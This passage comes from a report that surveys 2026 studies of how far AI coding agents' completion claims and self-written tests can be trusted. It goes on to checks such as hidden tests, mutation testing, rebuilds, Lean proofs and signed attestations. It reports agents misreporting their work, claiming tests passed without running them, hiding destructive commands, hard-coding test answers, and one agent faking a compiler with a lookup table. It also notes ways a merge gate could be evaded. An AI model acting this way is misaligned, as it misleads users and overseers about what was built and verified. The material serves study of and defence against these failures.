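Macro-F1 combines both kinds of error and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this and the simpler request missed it. FaithDetector also raised some needless alarms. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there.

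These results make automatic checking of reports look practical, but the same team wrote the annotations and built the detector. The team acknowledges that the two may share errors. The detector also relies on the session's records, so its accuracy is limited by what they contain. SWE-chat covers only public repositories whose developers chose to publish their logs, and the researchers could not restore the original systems to retest the claims.

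### Why other studies found fewer false claims

Three other studies from the autumn of 2026 report lower figures.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five models to build new agents, extend existing ones and tune them towards a target. They compared 61 final reports from the building and tuning tasks with each run's records. Nine reports claimed a completion that the records contradicted. Every report of partial failure matched the records. In 13 of the 33 runs that extended an existing agent and delivered something, the resulting agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted.

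In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four commercial coding agents three-step tasks in small web services and compared their messages with the results of tests they could neither see nor edit. Of the agents' 209 completion claims, 11 were over-claims, which Dhuri defined as claims made when fewer than half of these tests passed.

All 11 over-claims came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, in the part of the study where the repository contained a page of coding rules. Under one rule, agents had to require a special key on any request that a client might repeat. Codex applied the rule to parts of the service that the task hadn't mentioned, wrote tests that included the key, and truthfully reported that they passed. The hidden tests never sent the key, so most of them failed. Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's reading was defensible, so these over-claims look more like a disagreement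 over the specification than false reports.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of model and harness through six small scenarios, three times each. Each scenario had a right solution and a shortcut that looked finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared the agents' final messages with their command logs, counting runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, but most combinations never did.

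| Study | Sample | What counted as a bad claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real work | Any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37% of reports |
| *AgentSWE* | 61 reports on building or tuning agents | Completion that the run's records contradict | 15% of reports |
| Dhuri | 209 completion claims about small web services | Completion claimed with under half of the hidden tests passing | 5% of claims |
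| Parikh | 12 runs per combination in small repositories | A shortcut reported as a finished job | None for most combinations |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When the repository had no rules file, Dhuri's agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests, so they had few failures to misreport. The main program files in his repositories were only 57 to 123 lines long. The real sessions in SWE-chat involved deployments, several branches and bugs that nobody had yet understood, which gave agents more chances to make mistakes and misdescribe their work.

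How each study defines a false report matters nearly as much. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported statement, including a wrong number of files, while Dhuri counted only claims of completion for work that failed most of its tests. Dhuri's rule might have excluded the database report, because the agent claimed an effect without saying that the whole task was done. *AgentSWE* reported a rate of only 15% because it counted a claim only if the run's own records contradicted it. Its rate would probably have been much higher under Dhuri's rule, since the agents built from scratch in that study averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, so few claims of completion could have been right.

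The studies also used different models and harnesses. Dhuri tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol in October 2026, while *AgentSWE* used mostly older models. In Parikh's study, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted a user's false statement without objection in three of six replies under Gemini CLI and in all six under another harness. A rate measured for a model may therefore not hold when its harness changes. No study has varied the task, the definition and the model separately, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

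The low counts are also weak evidence that the true rates are low. A combination with no false reports in 12 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence). Dhuri ran each combination of task and agent only once, and his 11 over-claims come from only four repositories.

Dhuri could read the commands in 288 steps by Claude Code and Codex, and in all of them the agent had run the tests before its final message. Current agents seem to rarely invent test runs, so a company that signs test output to catch invented runs is guarding against an uncommon failure and should worry more about what the tests can detect.

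### Tests that agents write for themselves

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks from 53 open-source projects. In each task, the agent built one feature in 2 to 10 stages, adding to its own earlier code. The researchers ran hidden tests after every stage and did not tell the agent whether the stage had worked.

In 73.8% of stages, the agent's own last test passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the agent's last test failed, the stage still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time.

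Odds show how weak this evidence is. The odds that a stage is right are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, and a passing self-test multiplies them by

(0.527 / 0.473) ÷ (0.504 / 0.496) ≈ 1.1

The invented test suite in the example of agents A and B, which caught 80% of faulty changes, would multiply them by five.

The result of the previous stage is much more informative than the agent's own test.

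| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages that passed after the agent's own test had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The 24.5% figure is so low mainly because later stages inherited faults. After a stage failed, agents overlooked the error 94.9% of the time, and their tests rarely covered earlier stages. In each row, a passing self-test adds only one or two percentage points.

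Agents keep editing until their tests pass, so a pass partly reflects when they stopped editing. An agent that misreads the specification is also likely to put the same mistake into both the code and the test. In one study, even when an agent's checks covered every requirement of a stage, the stage passed the hidden tests only 54.9% of the time. The researchers examined 60 stages that passed such complete checks but failed the hidden tests. In most of them (34), a specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the code got wrong. In another 12 the behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 the agent would have had to infer it from the existing code.

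In 18% of the failures, the hidden tests didn't compile with the agent's code, most often because the code lacked a name the tests require or used the wrong types. The agent's own tests would not detect this, since they use whatever names the agent chose.

In 321 of the 367 stages where an agent's own last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or older than it, but it had checked this on the starting code in only 23. The explanation may often have been right, since the code passed the hidden tests in nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test.

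Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in *FeatureArc*, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages where its self-tests had passed and 68.1% of stages where they had failed, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from its self-tests. Three language models classified the self-test results from the session logs, and a researcher who checked a sample agreed with them in 163 of 179 cases.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. The agent submitted its work on each request when it believed the work was finished, so every submission was a claim of completion. Depending on the model, 16 to 34% of submissions failed the hidden tests, including failures caused by earlier mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta write that the agents' own tests "barely lower the chance of a miss".

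The models also reviewed finished implementations, half of which were wrong. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The test was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, but review agents in real projects face the same kind of mistake, since their job is to find what the first agent missed.

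Tests can be weak even when they don't come from the agent. In *AgentSWE*, the evaluators let the models try their new agents on two example cases before delivery. Eleven runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on these cases but averaged 9.9 on six hidden ones. In one of these runs, the model had hard-coded the two examples. An accurate record of the example scores, signed by a party other than the agent, would not have revealed the low scores on the hidden cases.

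Similar tests get into real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to speed up open-source programs. For 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may confirm that a change broke nothing, but they can't show that it made the program faster. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 agent-written changes to test files. They warn that a test file with no explicit assertion runs the code without verifying its behaviour, so projects that require only the presence of a test file before merging overestimate how much has been checked.

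### Passing results that belong to another revision

A good test can pass without being evidence about the code that a customer gets. In one SWE-chat session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but its result showed an older commit. The old program was still running, and the build with the fix hadn't started. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

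Of the 339 disputed claims, 12 (3.5%) attributed work to the wrong revision. The share of such claims in ordinary reports is unknown, and users may overlook them more often than other errors because the reported work did happen.

Tests on a series of changes better show how quickly a result goes out of date. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, a later request broke a previously passing hidden test in 23 to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. A signed record of the earlier pass would still have been valid, and true of the earlier revision. In *FeatureArc*, the final code failed a test of the whole feature in 7.3% of the runs where every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour. This figure may be lower because the tasks were shorter, averaging 3.6 stages instead of 20 requests.

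Provenance tools are best suited to reducing this failure. The health check in the SWE-chat session showed the older commit, so a program that compared that commit with the fix's commit would have found the mismatch.

### Maintainers' judgments of changes that passed the tests

A project's maintainers can judge things that its tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which seems to be the latest study in which maintainers judged agents' changes that had already passed the tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes, all but 31 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real bugs that Dai and colleagues also drew on. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a change.

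The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the changes were incorrect. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments, and the maintainers reviewed the changes without their usual automatic checks. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

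The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for current agents, but no newer study of the same kind shows by how much. The baseline for human changes may stay accurate longer. If experienced maintainers reject about a third of the human changes that their own projects accepted, a signed approval depends partly on who reviewed the change.

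More recently, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presented a benchmark, built with help from more than 20 open-source developers, that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, maintainers don't judge each change themselves; the benchmark grades changes with hidden tests and criteria that maintainers wrote. In a survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers were less willing to accept a revision without further explanation when it was AI-generated than when a human wrote it, even if both had passed the automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The survey covered hypothetical changes, so its results measure trust more than quality.

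Even a fix that a maintainer has accepted may not do what the agent promised. *Merged, Not Measured* compared the speed of programs before and after 30 merged fixes by agents. Only 18 delivered the promised gain, and nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower.

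## Checks that test the change itself

A reviewer who can't rely on an agent's report or the agent's own tests needs other evidence about the change. Several kinds of check can provide it, and a few would have exposed the fault in the rate limiter. The checks differ in which errors they catch and who has to run them.

### Test results that expire when the code changes

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that discards only the test results an edit could have affected. Discarding every result after each edit would also prevent a team from relying on out-of-date ones, but the team would then have to repeat every test after a one-word change to a help page.

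Assay treats each directory of a repository as a module and works out which modules import which others. It gives every module a hash that covers the module's own files and the hashes of the modules it imports. Suppose the web service has four modules. The module api answers requests and imports limiter and pages, and limiter imports clock. If f(m) is the digest of the files in module m, and H is the hash function, then

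c(clock) = H(f(clock))
c(pages) = H(f(pages))
c(limiter) = H(f(limiter), c(clock))
c(api) = H(f(api), c(limiter), c(pages))

The tests for limiter and pages pass, and Assay stores each result with the module's current hash. An agent then edits clock. This changes c(clock), and therefore c(limiter) and c(api), but not c(pages). The result for limiter has expired, while the result for pages is still current.

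Tiwari and colleagues prove that a result expires exactly when the module or anything it depends on changes. To see what this saves, they simulated random edits to four modules at a time in five open-source projects.

| What each result is tied to | Results to repeat | Necessary repeats missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 100% | None |
| The module and everything it depends on | 8 to 82% | None |
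| The module's own files | 2 to 57% | 23 to 68% |

The "none" in the middle row is reliable only if Assay has found every dependency. For most languages, Assay finds imports by matching patterns in the text, so it can miss dependencies that a program sets up only while running.

Assay also has a merge gate, which a team would run on its own server. The gate requires current, signed results for every module the change could affect, and someone other than their author has to accept them. In twelve scripted cases, the gate passed the three honest ones and blocked all nine cheats. In one cheat, the script broke the code, put a placeholder in place of the test that would have failed, and got a careless reviewer to accept the result. The gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. It compares only the number of tests, so an agent that added one trivial test for each one it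 removed would probably get through.

Tiwari and colleagues designed both the cheats and the checks, so the nine-out-of-nine result mostly shows that the gate works as they intended. They recommend that outsiders try to defeat it. They also warn that the gate doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence, because a reviewer can accept a weak set of tests, and that an agent that can read the signing key can forge the records.

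The gate would pass the rate limiter, whose test ran on exactly the code in commit 41ab. It could also keep a result that is no longer true. Suppose the service started with one server and the owner later added two more. If the team records the number of servers outside the repository, or in a settings file that limiter doesn't import, c(limiter) stays the same, and the old result, "each account is held to 100 requests", would still count as current. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tying claims to infrastructure plans in the same way, which would solve this if the team thought to do it.

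### Tests that the agent has not seen

Hidden tests catch code that works only on the examples the agent could see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature by itself, while the hidden tests combined the same features and required nothing beyond the specification.

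Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests. Claude Code's scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the method for choosing among its attempts. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, but the software that chose among attempts picked the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

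Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a second table. Much of the gap between visible and hidden scores looks like ordinary failure to build something difficult, although the *SpecBench* paper calls all of it "reward hacking". The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and current models may do better.

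Showing agents the harder, combined tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added these tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

Someone other than the agent has to run hidden tests on a copy of its files that the agent can no longer change. In Ghosh's system, after the agent's container has stopped, the host computer copies the files and then runs the hidden tests in new containers.

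A hidden test can still be a poor one. For example, a hidden test of the rate limiter that started only one server would pass, just as the agent's own test did.

### Tests written from the requirement

A tester who reads the agent's code may adopt the agent's interpretation of the task. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave the specification to a second agent that had seen neither the code nor the first agent's conversation.

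The first agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small web services five times each and wrote tests for them. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests, so they had no known faults. The researchers therefore measured the agent's tests on 46 planted faults, each a single edit to a correct reference program. Two models from other companies prepared the faults for two of the services.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found |
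|---|---|
| The agent that built the service | 85% |
| A new session of the same model, using only the specification | 91% |
| The same, with a second round of tests after reading the code | 95% |
| A model from another company, with both rounds | 85% |

The new session's two rounds found 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The other 34 were ties, including every fault in one of the services. Where the results differed, the builder had usually written the code correctly but not tested it. For example, a key that prevents a repeated payment should belong to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the new session's tests caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

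Testing with a model from another company didn't help in this study, although such a model might be expected to detect different problems. The study compared only one pair of models, so the second may have been a weaker tester.

Independent tests can also be wrong. When Sion and April used the full set as a gate, it blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a bug in their test software, but after they fixed it, the gate still blocked 8 of 15. A typical bad test required something that the specification left open. A team that uses such a gate needs someone to decide whether a test is wrong when the builder disputes it.

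Writing tests from the specification also reveals its ambiguities. Sessions that started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of the runs. Such questions might be the best chance of catching the rate limiter's fault, because a tester who reads "limit each account to 100 requests a minute" may ask how many servers share the limit. But this method is unreliable, since none of the sessions asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which was the researchers' own example of an ambiguity.

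Sion and April distinguish errors in meeting a specification from errors in what it assumes about the real system. The rate limiter's fault is a wrong assumption, and they argue that testing against the specification alone can't find such errors. Their sample report for a payment service lists "concurrent retries across replicas" (copies of the service running side by side) as not verified. With a similar line in the rate limiter's record, the owner would have known what nobody had tested.

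### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small error, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if they give a different result on it than on the original program. Otherwise, the mutant survives. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

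The agent's test of the rate limiter checks only that one server refuses the 101st request. A tool might plant these four errors:

| Planted error | Agent's test | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 200 | Fails | Killed |
| The count never increases | Fails | Killed |
| The server refuses the hundredth request too | Passes | Survives |
| The count never resets | Passes | Survives |

The score is 2/4, or 50%. The team could raise it to 100% by adding two tests, one checking that the hundredth request succeeds and one checking that the account can send requests again a minute later. Both tests are worth having, but commit 41ab would still pass the improved set. A mutation tool makes small changes to existing code, and this code never had a shared counter to change.

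Anyone with the code and its tests can run the tool, but it must rerun the tests for every mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system at Meta that uses one agent to plant faults, another to recognise these mutants, and a third to write tests that kill the rest.

A team can use mutation scores to choose a model for writing tests, but the scores are a less reliable guide to whether a particular set of tests is good enough. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had eleven models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those with higher mutation scores also wrote tests that caught more of the original bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Among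 sets of tests from the same model, the correlation was weak.

When an LLM writes the tests, the choice of model seems to matter more than the prompt. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that the model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the prompt did, though it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in those scores.

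Mutation testing doesn't work for finding a bug that is already in the code, like the one in the rate limiter, because it starts from tests that pass, and a test that exposes the bug would fail. A model may also write the bug into its tests. In one of the Java examples, a method should have treated two pieces of text with the same characters as equal, but it returned "false" when the program stored them in different ways. A model that read the faulty method wrote a test requiring "false". An agent writing more tests for the rate limiter could make the same mistake and require three servers to accept 300 requests.

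### Rebuilding the program elsewhere

An independent rebuild can show whether the file that customers receive came from the source code that people tested. Another party compiles commit 41ab with the same tools on its own machines and compares the digest of the result with 9f3c. The build has to be reproducible, meaning it produces identical bytes every time, so developers often have to remove details such as the time of the build.

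If the digests match, those tools produce 9f3c from commit 41ab, unless someone interfered with both builds in the same way. SLSA argues that a rebuild would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because a rebuilder doesn't share the original project's poisoned cache. The argument is convincing, although SLSA doesn't report that any rebuilder caught them. But only people with a program's source code can rebuild it, and SolarWinds' customers did not have the source code for Orion.

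A rebuild of the rate limiter would match the original file exactly, so it would also let an account make 300 requests a minute. Rebuilding reproduces every fault in the source, including a backdoor like the one in xz's release archive.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler can hide a backdoor in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes it add both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself, then deletes them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler. Someone who rebuilds the login program with the same compiler gets the same backdoor and a matching digest.

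David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T an unrelated compiler. The checker computes

X = the result of compiling s with T
Y = the result of compiling s with X

and compares Y with A. The files X and A will differ, because T generates different machine code. But if A is honest, X and A both do what s describes, so they should produce the same output when they compile s. If A was itself made by compiling s with A, and the build is reproducible, Y will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, then X and Y will be free of them, and Y will differ from A. An attacker would have to put matching alterations in both compilers to escape detection. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, and somebody still has to examine the source for faults.

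### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests try only particular ones. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a rule the customer chose, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The customer's computer checks the proof against the program before running it. If someone has altered the program, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule. The customer doesn't need to know who wrote the program or to verify a signature, but has to trust the proof checker and choose the right rule.

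For a long time, such proofs took too much work for most software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The post also describes an experiment with a program that unpacks files in the Zstandard compression format. The format's documentation gives three sample tables for testing one part of such a program, but AI models proved in about 20 minutes that every table the code produces has the right size and structure. The proofs were in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Once the statement to be proved is right, the existence of a proof matters far more than its contents.

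The largest example is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August 2026. It has about 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read closely. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line goal. Lean and a separate checker called nanoda both checked the proof. Another program confirmed that the statement the agents proved matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Because these checks test the proof itself, a signed log of the agents' sessions would add no evidence that the theorem is true.

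Users of a proof have to check what it assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof, only a few lines long, that Lean accepted. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled program returned the whole text. The security company used this disagreement to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The false proof relied on an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust its compiler, and Lean shows this axiom when a user lists the axioms the proof uses. The flaw was not in the kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. The agents' proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't depend on this flaw.

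Agents have also begun to produce verified software. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. One theorem is that compressing any data, up to a size limit, and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, but the converted library, called lean-zip, has further proofs about the compression method.

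kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. A Claude agent fed the library's code deliberately malformed files in more than 105 million runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere. A small malicious file could crash the part that reads archives, for which nobody had proved anything, and Lean's own runtime had a memory error that could affect any program written in Lean.

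Faults can also remain in verified code if nobody states the property that would rule them out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software with proofs. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a key-derivation routine passed every proof despite having values in the wrong order. Verification is also harder at scale. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 Lean projects, the strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications but couldn't keep whole projects consistent.

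For the rate limiter, let aᵢ be the number of an account's requests that server i accepts in one minute. The agent could prove that aᵢ ≤ 100 for every server and every possible sequence of requests. The owner wanted

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 100

and the agent's theorem guarantees only that the sum is at most 300. No valid proof of the owner's inequality exists for commit 41ab, because 100 accepted requests on each server would contradict it. A gate that demanded such a proof would have blocked the change. But somebody would have had to write the inequality, and that person would have had to know about the three servers. The reviewer's task would be easier, though, because a missing sum is easier to notice in one line of mathematics than in a long program.

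Writing the formal statement would also have raised the question of what "minute" means. An account could send 100 requests just before the count resets and 100 just after. This is within the limit if "a minute" means each period between resets, but exceeds it if "a minute" means any 60 seconds. Under the stricter reading, the code would be wrong even on one server.

### Facts outside the change

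Bashi's engineers found review most useful when they checked a change against something outside the diff. For the rate limiter, a reviewer could open the deployment settings, see three servers, and ask where the count is kept. This catches mistaken assumptions about other systems, but the reviewer needs access to those systems and has to think of the right question. There is little data on how many faults reviewers catch this way.

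A "verification contract" can make the question harder to overlook. Sion and April propose that a person approve one before anyone writes code. For each requirement, the contract lists what the team must demonstrate, how, and which questions remain open. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so it stays readable even if agents write a lot of code. For the rate limiter, the contract might require the limit to hold across all servers. The idea is untested, since the study gave its testing agents plain specifications without contracts.

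A team could also write down each assumption in a form that software can check. If the rate limiter came with the note "servers = 1", a program could compare the note with the deployment settings before every release and block the change if they didn't match. The program would also catch the mismatch if the owner added two servers a year later, when nobody was reviewing the rate limiter.

Monitoring after release can catch errors that nobody predicted. The team could have the monitoring program add up the requests that all three servers accept from each account and send an alert when the total for a minute passes 100. The first account to send 150 requests in a minute would trigger the alert, even though each server would have counted only about 50. The program has to use the total because no single server's count would ever pass 100.

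Only the service's operator can run this check, because outsiders can't see the traffic. By the time an alert arrives, customers have already been using the faulty version, so the method suits faults that do little harm before someone repairs them. It would also miss a fault that no customer had triggered yet. Sion and April suggest adding each incident to the contract as a new requirement or an open question, so that later versions must pass a test for it.

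### Signing the result of a check

An attestation can carry the result of any of these checks. It would state that a particular checker ran a particular check on a particular digest, with a particular outcome. For the rate limiter, a test service might sign this constructed statement:

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The file with digest 9f3c |
| Checker | The owner's test service, running separately from the agent |
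| Check | The digest of a test that sends 101 requests through the load balancer |
| Environment | Three servers with the production settings |
| Outcome | Failed, because the service accepted all 101 requests |

The evidence that the rate limiter is wrong comes from the test, not the signature. If the service had only one server, the test would have passed and this statement would be different, but the four entries in the original record would be the same.

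A statement about a rebuild should identify the source commit and the compiler. A mutation score means little without the list of planted errors. A statement about a proof should include the theorem, the axioms and the version of the checker. If the proof is available, customers can check it themselves, so the attestation only saves them time.

A checker should sign failures as well as passes, as Assay does. Otherwise an operator could run an unreliable test twenty times and publish the one pass. Storing the evidence behind each result lets others repeat the judgment. In one of Ghosh's studies, software recomputed all 1,275 signed verdicts from the stored evidence and got the same answers. But outsiders still have to trust Ghosh's claim that the signing keys never left the host computer.

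A signed test failure protects customers only if their software checks for it, and GitHub's verification tool ignores it once any other attestation passes. Customers would need a policy that rejects a file unless it has a passing result for this test from this test service. If the policy accepted any passing test result, the agent's one-server test would satisfy it.
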